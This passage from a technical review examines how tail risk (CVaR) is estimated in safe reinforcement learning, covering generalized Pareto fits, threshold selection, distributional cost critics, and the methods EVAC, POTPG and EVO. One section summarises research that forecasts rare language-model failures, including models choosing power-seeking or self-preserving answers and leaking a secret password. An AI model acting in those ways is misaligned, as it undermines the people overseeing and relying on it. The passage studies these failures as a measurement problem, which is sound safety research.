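| 20 | 400 | 0.27 | 4.2 | 23 | 5.9 | under one tail episode |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 12.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

With 400 episodes, an ordinary error in ξ can halve the estimate or nearly triple it. The low value of ξ is negative, which implies that no episode could have a cost above about 14.6, although the true distribution has no maximum.

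The standard errors for the fit use the joint variance of ξ and σ given by Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*. Errors in the two parameters tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel, so varying ξ alone somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Even with the joint variance, the fit is only modestly more precise than the plain average. At 10,000 episodes, the fit has a standard error of 1.2 using 500 exceedances, and the average has a standard error of 1.4 using ten. The difference is small because extrapolating from the 5% level to the 0.1% level magnifies errors in ξ.

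The gain from the fit is larger when the tail is heavier. In the same set-up, averaging needs about 1.2 times as many episodes as the fit for equal precision when ξ = 0, 1.5 times as many when ξ = 0.2 and 2.9 times as many when ξ = 0.4. When ξ is 0.5 or more, the plain average has no finite standard error, but the fit still has one as long as ξ is below 1. These ratios overstate the gain because they assume that the GPD is exactly right above the threshold.

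### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold yields more exceedances from the same episodes. If the GPD in the example held down to the cost that 20% of episodes exceed, 400 episodes would supply 80 exceedances instead of 20. Four times as many exceedances would usually halve the standard error of CVaR, but here it would fall only from 5.9 to 4.5 because the fit would extrapolate further. A lower threshold also brings in ordinary episodes, whose costs may be a poor guide to the extremes, and the standard error does not measure the resulting bias.

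Two plots help a tester look for a compromise. A mean-excess plot shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average amount by which costs above v exceed it. Under a GPD that holds from u upwards, this average is

(σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

so the plot should become a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). It is level for an exponential tail and rises by 0.25 per unit of cost in the example. A parameter stability plot shows the fitted ξ at each threshold, and the tester looks for the lowest threshold above which it stays roughly constant. Both plots are hard to read. As *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) explains, neighboring estimates depend on each other and the uncertainty grows as the threshold rises. A curve can therefore look stable merely because its points share most of their data.

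A learning algorithm may need thousands of thresholds, too many for a person to choose by inspecting plots. Troop and colleagues therefore use an automated test from *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016). In their 2019 experiments, they list 50 candidate thresholds, from the 70% quantile up to the VaR level, and fit a GPD to the excesses above each. An Anderson-Darling test measures how far the excesses depart from the fitted curve, giving extra weight to the ends of the distribution, and produces a p-value for each threshold. Starting from the lowest threshold, a stopping rule called ForwardStop finds the largest j for which the average of −ln(1 − p) over the first j thresholds is at most 0.1. It rejects those j thresholds and selects the next one. The procedure also rejects any fit with ξ above 0.9, to keep the CVaR estimate from becoming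 extremely large.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that the fitted curve is right when there are few exceedances, because the test rarely rejects a smooth curve fitted to 20 observations. The test also checks the curve only where there are data, while the estimate depends on its shape beyond the largest observed costs.

Belzile and Davison tried many threshold-selection methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova in Italy. The mean-excess plot seemed to settle near 50 mm, but an automated version of the same plot selected the lowest candidate, 13.6 mm, which left 663 exceedances. Another automated rule selected either 47.6 mm, which left 54 exceedances, or a higher threshold that left only 20, depending on which part of the data it could search. The 100-year rainfall estimated from the GPD fits hardly changed with the threshold, even though ξ did. For a tail constraint, it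 therefore makes sense to recompute CVaR itself over a range of thresholds and distrust the estimate if it changes much.

### Where extrapolation beat averaging

Troop and colleagues tested the method on simulated costs with a known CVaR. In the 2019 experiments, they drew up to 5,000 costs per run at α = 0.1%, so even a complete run had only about five tail observations. Plain averaging usually did better early in a run, and extrapolation did better later. As the sample grew, extrapolation became the closer estimate in most runs before it had the lower root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. Between those two points, it was therefore often a little better than averaging but occasionally much worse. Troop and colleagues suspect that the large errors came from fits with ξ near the 0.9 cutoff.

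The published version, Troop, Godin and Yu (2022), *Best-Arm Identification Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, used 20,000 costs per run at α = 0.2%, which gives about 40 tail observations. Extrapolation reduced the root-mean-square error most clearly for three families of distributions with truly heavy tails. It helped less for lognormal and Weibull costs, whose limiting ξ is zero, and lost to averaging on some of them. The average estimates over 1,000 runs show how far the fit can be off even with this much data:

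| Cost distribution | True CVaR | Averaging | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burr(0.75, 2), heavy tail | 184.5 | 182.8 | 221.7 |
| Burr(2, 1), heavy tail | 44.7 | 44.1 | 42.5 |
| Lognormal(2, 1) | 183.8 | 182.7 | 192.7 |
| Lognormal(1, 1.5) | 352.0 | 350.5 | 429.5 |
| Weibull(0.5, 1) | 53.1 | 52.9 | 56.3 |

The tails of lognormal and Weibull costs fall off slowly near the threshold, as a heavy tail would, and faster further out. A curve fitted near the threshold extends the slow decay too far, which causes the overestimates. An estimate that is 22% too high errs on the safe side, but the method can also underestimate, as in the Burr(2, 1) row.

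Troop and colleagues also used the estimates to pick the least risky of five options, and extrapolation led to fewer wrong choices at every budget they tried. Ranking options is easier than checking whether one meets a limit, because a bias that inflates all five estimates equally doesn't change their order.

In their 2021 paper, they try to remove the bias by estimating how quickly the tail approaches its GPD limit. The corrected estimate had the lowest root-mean-square error in nearly all the simulations, which again used heavy-tailed costs. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true CVaR about as often as they should in most cases, but only 73% of the time for one Burr distribution that approaches the limit slowly, even with 50,000 observations. Belzile and Davison consider the quantities needed for this kind of correction extremely difficult to estimate, and doubt that data analysis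 can make use of them. The 73% coverage supports their view, because the correction matters most when convergence is slow.

### When the fitted curve is the wrong one

Those simulations all use independent observations from distributions whose smooth tails each follow a single formula. Costs from a learned policy can violate both conditions.

Dependence is the easiest problem to avoid. Episodes that start from independently drawn states satisfy the independence assumption, but costs at successive steps and overlapping windows from one operating log do not. Their exceedances come in clusters. If 100 exceedances form 20 clusters of nearly equal costs, the standard error of ξ is closer to 0.27 than to 0.12. The traditional remedy is to keep only the highest value in each cluster.

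Episode length also puts a cap on costs. Suppose the cap in the example is 7, so that every cost above 7 becomes exactly 7. The true CVaR falls from 8.7 to 6.8. More than three quarters of batches of 400 episodes never reach the cap, so they give the fit no information about it. Even if the fit recovered ξ and σ perfectly, it would still give a CVaR of 8.7, which is higher than the highest possible cost. A tester who knows the maximum can cut the fitted curve off there. If a policy gets stuck and incurs the maximum cost in a noticeable share of episodes, the distribution has a spike at the cap that no GPD can reproduce, so it is better to count those episodes separately.

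Mixtures of failure modes are more dangerous because they make the estimate too low. If the example has no cap but includes a second kind of failure that costs 100 and occurs in 0.05% of episodes, that failure makes up half of the worst 0.1% and raises the true CVaR from 8.7 to about 55. A batch of 2,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such failure. In that case, the fit uses about 100 exceedances from the milder mode and may pass every goodness-of-fit test, but it estimates the CVaR at around 8.7, with a standard error of 2.6.

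Defenders of extrapolation can rightly reply that averaging fails here too. If the sample doesn't include the second failure mode, the mean of its two worst episodes is also far below 55. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) argues more generally that if a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecaster that observes only common inputs can predict the rare ones.

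The reply shows that extrapolation is no worse than averaging when a failure mode is missing from the data, but it doesn't make the extrapolated figure reliable. Averaging also has two advantages. If the severe failure occurs once in the 2,000 episodes, the average of the two worst jumps to roughly 54, while the fit has to describe both modes with one curve. And an average of two episodes is obviously unreliable, whereas a fit to 100 exceedances comes with a standard error that can make it look more reliable than it is. The bound based on the rule of three avoids both problems because it assumes only a maximum cost, not a tail shape. After 2,000 episodes without a severe failure, it allows a failure rate of up to 0.15%, enough to fill the worst 0.1% completely. If a failure can cost at most 100, the bound on CVaR at α = 0.1% is therefore 100, which correctly shows that the data cannot exclude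 a value of 55.

### Forecasting rare language model failures

The most direct test of tail extrapolation on learned systems comes from language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of many thousands of prompts will be. For each test prompt, the method computes the probability p that the model produces a given harmful output, so it can work even when no test prompt has caused a failure. It then converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.

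They then assume the upper tail of the scores decays exponentially, so the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it until the share reaches one in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. In GPD terms, this fixes ξ at zero on the transformed scale instead of estimating it. That removes the main source of variance in the worked example, but the forecast still depends on the assumption of exponential decay.

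The main experiments covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and split them into test and deployment sets. The deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, 10 to 900 times as many as the test sets. Forecasts of the highest probability in the deployment set were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%.

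Other experiments gave smaller errors. Jones and colleagues asked whether a model given a new system prompt would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Much of this advantage disappeared on the questions that need a forecast, where the probability had stayed below one half throughout testing. On those, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline.

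Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to the particular test set, that it comes without an uncertainty estimate, and that they did not study differences between test and deployment prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also objects that they used the probability of one handwritten output as a stand-in for harm, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples per prompt. They ran a smaller check with repeated sampling, counting any answer that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

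Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a dataset of chatbot conversations. The score measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it extrapolated to only about eight times the size of the test set, less than in any of the main experiments of Jones and colleagues.

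Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. When the line is fitted to the ten highest test scores, random variation in those scores tends to raise the forecast, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw overestimates more often than underestimates. Curvature in the tail raises the forecast if the tail is lighter than exponential and lowers it if the tail is heavier. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set also lowers it. Adding test prompts of the same kinds reduces the random error, but the error from missing prompts remains until the test set is large enough to include them. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two prompt distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once deployment is large enough.

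They propose training the model so that its tail follows the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. The result depended on a rule blocking training signals that would raise a prompt's risk score. In a run without the rule and with a fixed split between test and deployment prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

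## How cost critics estimate tails during training

The methods described so far need complete episodes from one fixed policy. The policy changes with every update during training, so a batch of several thousand episodes would soon be out of date. Most training methods therefore compute CVaR from a distributional cost critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost and learns from single steps.

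### Learning from later predictions

Suppose the policy takes action a in state s, incurs a cost c and reaches state s′, where its next action is a′. Let Z(s, a) be the discounted cost from action a onwards, with discount factor γ. It satisfies the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as c + γ × Z(s′, a′)

Nobody knows the true distribution of Z(s′, a′), so the algorithm uses the critic's current prediction of it. One update has three steps.

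1. Draw a past step (s, a, c, s′) from the replay buffer, where the algorithm stores its experience, and choose a′ with the current policy.
2. Take the predicted cost distribution for (s′, a′), multiply it by γ and add c. The prediction usually comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target stable.
3. Adjust the prediction for (s, a) towards this target.

In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means updating the prediction for one state using the prediction for a later one. It is unrelated to the resampling method of the same name. Bootstrapping lets the critic learn from every step, but a failure 200 steps into an episode affects the prediction for the starting state mainly through the predictions for the states in between. If those predictions don't account for the failure, the prediction for the starting state won't either.

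*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors build up over repeated updates. It measures error with a version of the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square gap between the quantiles of two distributions. For a fixed policy, each round of updates multiplies the existing error by γ and adds the error made in fitting the new target. If the fitting error never exceeds ε, the total settles at or below ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel.

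### What each type of critic assumes about the tail

A critic needs some way to represent a distribution, and the choice determines what it can predict beyond the costs it has learned from.

| Critic | What it learns | What it assumes about the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (early WCSAC) | A mean and a variance | The tail is normal |
| Fixed grid (C51) | The probability of each of 51 preset values | Nothing lies above the top of the grid |
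| Fixed quantiles (QR-DQN) | The cost at each of a set of preset quantile levels | Nothing lies above the highest learned quantile |
| Sampled quantiles (IQN) | A function that turns any quantile level into a cost | No formula: the network interpolates or extrapolates |
| Flow model | A gradual transformation of random noise into costs | No formula: the tail is where the most extreme noise ends up |

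WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic, 2021) trains a policy against the CVaR of a Gaussian cost critic. For a normal distribution, CVaR at a given α is a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.06 at α = 5%, 2.67 at 1% and 3.37 at 0.1%. Real costs may not be normally distributed. For exponential costs with mean 1, a Gaussian critic with the correct mean and variance gives a CVaR of 3.67 at α = 1%, but the true value is 5.61.

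The error can also go the other way. For the policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes at a cost of 100, the Gaussian estimate at α = 5% is 6.6, while the true CVaR is 2. At α = 0.1%, the estimate is 10.7 and the true CVaR is 100. A Gaussian critic therefore overestimates this policy's tail risk at the usual level and greatly underestimates it at the level where CVaR measures how severe the failures are.

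Gao and colleagues made the same objection to WCSAC and found that it clearly exceeded the cost limit on two simulated tasks, a car driving in circles and a running robot. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* tested a later version of WCSAC, which used sampled quantiles instead of the Gaussian, on the same two tasks. Its average costs were 15.8 and 0, both under the limit of 25. The change of critic may explain the difference, but the two papers also used networks of different sizes, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

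Unlike a Gaussian, a fixed grid can represent several separate failure modes, but it cannot represent costs above its maximum. If the grid ends at 50, a failure with a cost of 100 counts as 50, and more training will not correct this. Extending the grid to the highest possible cost fixes this but makes the grid coarser.

A critic that learns fixed quantiles doesn't need a preset cost range, but it does need enough quantile levels to cover the tail. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at the 98.4% level. At α = 1%, the whole tail lies beyond that level, so the CVaR estimate is just the highest quantile. For exponential costs with mean 1, this gives 4.16 instead of the true 5.61, even if the critic has learned every quantile perfectly. With 200 quantiles, the estimate is 5.44.

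IQN (implicit quantile networks) avoids the cut-off because the algorithm can ask for any level up to 100%. The difficulty is learning those levels. Quantile regression trains the 99% quantile by penalising an estimate that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is equally far too high, and the penalties balance when 1% of the targets lie above the estimate. Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, point out that this is imprecise where data are sparse. With N observations, the variance of the estimate at level τ is

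τ(1 − τ) / (N × f²)

where f is the probability density at that quantile. For exponential costs, this is 1/N at the median and 99/N at the 99% level.

Flow models have the same problem. They can produce a distribution of almost any shape, but the training targets are their only information about the shape of the far tail.

### Whole-episode CVaR and step-by-step CVaR

A critic trained on the Bellman equation above predicts the distribution of the total discounted cost from a state onwards. The CVaR of that distribution at the starting state is therefore the CVaR of the whole episode's discounted cost. An algorithm that puts a CVaR into the target instead of a distribution learns the nested CVaR.

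The CVaR of the whole episode and the nested CVaR can differ widely. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each of which costs 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, and let α = 10%. The total is 20 in 1% of episodes and 10 in 18%, so the CVaR of the whole episode is (1% × 20 + 9% × 10) / 10% = 11. The nested calculation starts at the second step, where the worst 10% of outcomes cost 10. It adds this 10 to every outcome of the first step and takes the worst 10% again, which gives 20. With ten such steps the nested CVaR is 100, the cost of an episode in which every step goes wrong, which happens once in ten billion episodes.

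Davar and colleagues minimise the CVaR of the whole episode and mention nested CVaR as an alternative that is consistent over time, meaning that a plan that is best at the start is still best later. That consistency is an advantage, but a limit on nested CVaR is a different safety claim from a limit on whole-episode CVaR.

Many methods use a third quantity, an average of CVaRs over states. The policy update in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, for example, averages the CVaR of the remaining cost over states sampled from the replay buffer. Such an average can understate the tail risk across episodes. Suppose one starting layout in ten always leads to a cost of 100 and the others always lead to a cost of 0. The CVaR is 100 for the bad layout and 0 for each of the rest, so the average is 10. But the worst 10% of all episodes each have a cost of 100, so the CVaR of the pooled episodes at α =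 10% is 100. The average over starting states can never exceed the pooled CVaR, because in the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression the average uses the best threshold η for each starting state, while the pooled CVaR uses one threshold for all of them.

The remaining cost also excludes the cost already accumulated in the episode. An episode with an accumulated cost of 20 is closer to the tail than one with none, even if both are now in the same state.

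### Few failures, old data and estimates that are too low

Even a critic that can represent the true tail has to learn it from the replay buffer. The buffer in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* holds a million steps, or about a thousand episodes of 1,000 steps. About ten of those episodes belong to the worst 1%, and they come from many versions of the policy. The algorithm may sample the same failure hundreds of times, but this provides no more evidence about how often such failures happen.

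Old steps remain valid because what follows a given action in a given state doesn't depend on the policy that chose the action, and the update picks the next action with the current policy. But many of the high costs in the buffer may come from behavior that the policy has since dropped, and there may be few steps from the states the current policy visits. Old episode totals can be out of date because they depend on every action of the old policy.

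If the resulting estimate is too low, it can weaken the constraint itself. Most of these methods penalize the reward by the predicted cost times a multiplier, which they raise while the risk is above the limit. WCSAC takes that risk from the critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* explains that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the multiplier stays low and violations continue. Its method, SL-SAC, sets the multiplier from the CVaR of recently observed episode costs, so a critic that underestimates the tail cannot keep the penalty low.

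That safeguard is sensible. SL-SAC's experiments use α = 50%, so half of the recent episodes count as the tail. At α = 1%, only one episode in a hundred is a tail episode on average, and the policy changes while those hundred are being collected.

### A bound on the critic's error

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* also gives a formula for how far an error in the learned quantiles can shift CVaR. Let e(τ) be the error at quantile level τ, and let δ be the root-mean-square error over all levels. CVaR averages the quantiles over the top fraction α of levels, so its error is at most

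(1/α) × ∫ |e(τ)| dτ, with τ running from 1 − α to 1

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the integral is at most √α × δ. Dividing by α gives

error in CVaR ≤ δ/√α

If the quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the CVaR error is at most 1.4δ at α = 50%, 10δ at α = 1%, and 32δ at α = 0.1%. To guarantee a CVaR within 5 of the truth at α = 1%, δ must therefore be at most 0.5. Bootstrapping makes the requirement stricter. If δ can be as large as 100ε, then ε must be at most 0.005, compared with a cost limit of 25.

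Given this bound, one remedy is to train against a lower limit, d − δ/√α. With d = 25 and α = 1%, this limit is positive only if δ is below 2.5. Keswani and colleagues did not apply this margin in their paper's experiments. They argue that the bound describes a worst case and that nobody can compute δ without the true distribution. They also note that the critic's training loss became low, which they take as a sign that δ was small.

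The second point is correct, but the other two are weak where failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of episodes at a cost of 100, and the critic predicts zero cost at every level. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10, and its CVaR at α = 1% is too low by 100, the maximum that the bound allows. Missing an ordinary failure is therefore enough to produce the worst case. The training loss wouldn't reveal this error, because it compares the critic with targets built from the critic's own predictions. If the buffer contains no failure, every target is zero and so is the loss.

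SL-SAC kept its average cost below 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in 30 test episodes for each of five training runs. It was also tested in a driving simulator with random traffic, where the average number of collisions and similar events was limited to 0.1. Its cost there was lower than that of the other methods but still above the limit. Neither experiment compares a predicted CVaR with an observed one.

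### Measured errors for a frozen policy

Measuring a critic's accuracy requires a fixed policy. Groom and colleagues froze a policy for a simulated robot arm that manipulates objects and trained five critics on that policy alone. They chose 1,578 combinations of state and action, restored the simulator to each one and ran the policy 200 times from there. They report the distance between each critic's predicted distribution of returns and the observed one, averaged over the middle half of the cases.

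| Critic | Type | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | Fixed grid | 12.2 |
| CODAC | Quantiles, with added pessimism | 16.4 |
| IQN | Sampled quantiles | 16.7 |
| FlowIQN | Flow model, the new method | 18.6 |
| Value Flows | Earlier flow model | 54.2 |

One extra unit of reward at every step would change the discounted return by about 100, so a distance of 12.2 is comparable to a constant error of 0.12 per step. These distances measure error across the whole distribution, not just in the tail. If the error were spread evenly over all quantile levels, CVaR would be off by about 12 for C51, but the bound allows an error of up to 122 at α = 1%. The experiment's 200 runs contain only two from the worst 1%, too few to measure CVaR well at that level.

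The best evidence on tails comes from a smaller task in which the algorithm must decide when to replace a machine, with CVaR at α = 10% as the objective. Policies trained with C51 and IQN reached a CVaR of −18.50, where higher is better, and FlowIQN reached −18.55. A flow model without FlowIQN's main change, a sorting step, reached only −20.08 and learned the policy that is best on average. The sorting step matches noise values to returns in order, from lowest to highest. Without it, the part of the output that the algorithm treats as the tail does not correspond to the lowest returns.

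FlowIQN understates the spread of costs when transitions are random, a flaw its developers acknowledge. Each recorded step shows only one of the possible next states, so FlowIQN learns the average of the quantiles across all the possible next states. If an action leads to a cost of 100 in 1% of cases and to no cost otherwise, that average is 1 at every quantile level. The predicted CVaR at α = 1% would be 1, but the true value is 100. The benchmark's dynamics were deterministic, so the 18.6 in the table doesn't include this error.

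The same paper shows that a policy's success can be a poor guide to its critic's accuracy. Value Flows had by far the least accurate critic, but policies trained with it solved 63% of one group of block-stacking tasks and 41% of a group of puzzles, compared with 64% and 31% for IQN.

### EVAC fits the tail to the critic's own predictions

Three methods use the GPD to improve the tail estimate during training. The earliest is Somayaji NS and colleagues' EVAC (extreme valued actor-critic), which divides the critic's distribution at the 96% quantile.

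1. A quantile critic represents everything below the threshold.
2. Two further networks predict the scale σ and shape ξ of a GPD for each state and action, which represents everything above it.
3. To build a target, the algorithm samples from the quantile critic 96% of the time and from the GPD 4% of the time, and then trains the quantile critic on the result.
4. It draws samples from the quantile critic above the 96% level and fits the GPD to them by maximum likelihood.
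5. It updates the policy to improve the CVaR of the combined distribution.

Because of the fourth step, the GPD is not fitted directly to observed returns. It smooths the critic's upper quantiles, which may make training steadier, but any error in those quantiles carries over to the fit, and drawing more samples from the critic adds no observed data.

Somayaji NS and colleagues also offer a proof that the GPD lowers the variance of high quantile estimates, and Gao and colleagues use the same argument for their method, but both groups assume that the tail contains as many observations as the full sample. With a threshold at the 96% level, this assumption makes the variance at the 99% level appear 33 times smaller. Only 4% of the observations lie above the threshold, and correcting for that leaves a reduction of about a quarter. Even that reduction requires knowing the threshold exactly. If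 the threshold is estimated from the same data, the two estimators in the proof are identical and the variance does not fall. A GPD can still help because it has only two parameters to fit, but in the earlier calculations this gain was modest unless the tail was heavy.

The main tests used three simulated walking robots. A robot that exceeded a speed or angle threshold had a 5% chance at each step of a penalty of 30 or 50. In slides about the work, Somayaji NS and colleagues call this an extreme rare event. The penalty is rare at any one step, but a robot that stays above the threshold for 100 steps of an episode has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Two navigation tasks used probabilities of 5% and 3%.

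The table compares EVAC with three other risk-averse methods. The distribution error is the average gap between the critic's predicted return quantiles and the observed ones.

| Robot | Unsafe steps, EVAC | Unsafe steps, others | Distribution error, EVAC | Distribution error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17% to 41% | 14.9 | 38 to 58 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11% to 56% | 0.6 | 29 to 87 |
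| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15% to 20% | 3.3 | 22 to 47 |

EVAC's policies clearly violated the constraints less, and the error columns are evidence of accuracy because they compare predictions with new runs of the trained policy. But the comparison uses only one starting state per robot and measures error over the whole distribution rather than the tail. Each critic also predicted the returns of its own policy, and a policy that avoids the penalty zone has a narrow range of returns, which is easier to predict. On Hopper, nearly all of EVAC's predicted and observed returns were around 129 to 130. Training critics with and without the GPD on the same frozen policy would show how much of the improvement comes from the GPD.

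The paper also reports a better CVaR for EVAC in all five of these tasks, but it defines that CVaR through the critic's own quantiles. A better CVaR doesn't always mean fewer unsafe steps. When Somayaji NS and colleagues lowered the threshold from the 96% to the 90% quantile on HalfCheetah, the share of unsafe steps rose from 2.9% to 35%, while the reported CVaR improved from 157 to 184.

### A policy gradient that uses fresh episodes

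POTPG, a 2024 method from Davar and colleagues, does not use a critic. It runs a batch of complete episodes with the current policy, selects a threshold automatically, fits a GPD to the total costs and computes CVaR. It then changes one policy parameter slightly and repeats the calculation with the same random seed and threshold. Dividing the difference between the two CVaR estimates by the change in the parameter gives the slope for that parameter. After doing this for every parameter, the method takes a step in the direction that lowers CVaR.

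The method uses no bootstrapping or stale data, but a policy with p parameters needs p + 1 batches of episodes for every update. With batches of 1,000 episodes, a small neural network with 10,000 parameters would need about ten million episodes per update. Davar and colleagues say that the method suits only policies with few parameters, and both of their tests use a policy with one parameter.

In the first test, costs follow an exact GPD whose scale depends on the policy parameter, so the assumed tail shape is right by construction. With α = 0.2% and 2,000 episodes per batch, plain averaging uses only four tail episodes. POTPG approached the best parameter faster for all three tail shapes, ξ = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its advantage grew with ξ. Its CVaR estimates were much more accurate at ξ = 0.8 but only slightly more accurate for the lighter tails, where it still found better policies. Finding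 a better policy requires identifying which parameter change lowers the risk, which can be done without accurately estimating the level of risk.

The second test is harder. A bank has sold a stock option and must choose what share of one kind of risk to hedge. Davar and colleagues first simulated a million price paths for each of many hedge ratios and found that the best ratio was 0.599, with a CVaR of 40.37 at α = 0.1%. They then ran both methods 100 times with batches of 1,000 or 10,000 paths, which contain about one or ten tail outcomes respectively. POTPG came much closer to both the best ratio and its CVaR, especially with the smaller batches, but neither method converged to the best ratio.

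This is the strongest evidence of accuracy for any of the three methods, because it uses a truly rare tail and an independent reference value. However, the reported error compares the estimate for the current policy with the true CVaR of the best policy, so it mixes errors in the estimate with shortcomings of the policy. Davar and colleagues fitted the GPD in this test using the mean and variance of the excesses, because maximum likelihood was less stable. This fit always gives a ξ below 1/2, so it would understate the heaviest tails.

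### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO), which Gao and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, extends the use of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to neural-network policies and constraints. It builds on constrained policy optimization, a standard method that limits the average cost. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and calculate the average cost.
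2. Collect the costs above that average, add adjusted costs from earlier policies, and fit a GPD to the excesses.
3. Read a quantile q from the fitted GPD.
4. Update the policy subject to the limit: average cost + q ≤ d.

The constraint therefore limits a quantile, like VaR, rather than CVaR. In practice it works like an average-cost limit with a safety margin of q.

EVO adjusts the quantile level during training, raising it while the average cost is above d and lowering it while the average is below d. If the average stays below d for long enough, the level can fall until q is zero, leaving only the ordinary limit on the average. A finished EVO policy therefore comes with no claim about a particular α.

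The threshold is a second departure from extreme value theory, which justifies the GPD only for high thresholds. Suppose 99% of episodes have costs spread evenly between 0 and 20, and 1% are severe failures that cost 200. The average cost is 11.9, and about 41% of episodes exceed it, nearly all of them ordinary. If the GPD is fitted to 20 costs above the average, there is a 61% chance that none comes from a severe failure, in which case the fitted curve describes only ordinary episodes with above-average costs.

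Gao and colleagues used a sample size of 20 in their experiments. Even if the GPD were the right curve and all 20 costs were above the threshold, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.27, as in the earlier example with 20 exceedances.

EVO adds costs from earlier policies to help with this, but the way it adjusts them gives the wrong tail. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action to the probability under the old policy. This is importance sampling, which gives the correct average but not the correct distribution. Suppose a risky action costs 100 and a safe one costs nothing, and that the old policy chose the risky action half the time and the new one chooses it 10% of the time. The ratio for the risky action is 0.2, so the adjusted data contain a cost of 20 half the time, whereas the new policy incurs a cost of 100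 in 10% of cases.

| | Possible costs | Average | CVaR at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, true distribution | 100 in 10% of cases, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Old costs after EVO's adjustment | 20 in 50% of cases, otherwise 0 | 10 | 20 |

The correct procedure keeps the cost at 100 and gives that observation a weight of 0.2 in the fit. EVO instead shrinks the cost itself, most of all for actions the policy is learning to avoid. If the new policy takes an action more often than the old one, the adjustment can produce costs higher than any real episode could have. A cumulative cost also depends on all the later actions in the episode, which a ratio for one action does not account for. Gao and colleagues show that including old samples makes the fitted GPD vary less, as expected with more data, but lower variance does not establish that the fit is centred on the right value.

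EVO nevertheless performed well as a training method. Gao and colleagues tested it on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with six training runs of ten million steps each and a cost limit of 25. Its average cost fell below the limit and stayed there, with rewards similar to those of constrained policy optimization. They use "zero constraint violations" to mean that the average cost stayed within the limit, and their main theorem also concerns the expected cost.

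Gao and colleagues do count individual episodes in one result. They divide each method's average reward by the share of its training episodes that broke the limit, and EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks. This supports the claim that EVO offers a better trade-off between reward and violations, but the combined score doesn't show how often its episodes broke the limit or by how much.

The evidence for the tail estimate is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted a GPD and a normal distribution to costs from training, and the GPD fitted better by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. But they tested the fits on the same data, and the statistic hardly depends on the size of the costs in the far tail. Moving the worst 1% of costs from 50 to 5,000 can change it by at most 0.01. Gao and colleagues also warn that the GPD may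 fit poorly when extreme costs are not much higher than normal ones.

Two of their other experiments suggest that EVO's success doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of the tail. On one task, EVO stayed within the limit with only 10 samples in the GPD fit, where the standard error of ξ would be about 0.4. When they replaced the GPD quantile with a constant, which contains no information about the tail, the policy still kept the average cost below the limit of 25, though it earned less reward than with the GPD quantile.

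## Collecting more evidence about rare failures

A cost critic learns from the failures that happen to occur during training, but an evaluator with a frozen policy has more control over what data to collect. If the policy runs in a simulator, the evaluator can start it in conditions where failures are likely. If a workflow has separate steps, they can run one step many times without running the rest. Both approaches put more failures into the sample than normal operation would, so the estimate has to correct for the excess.

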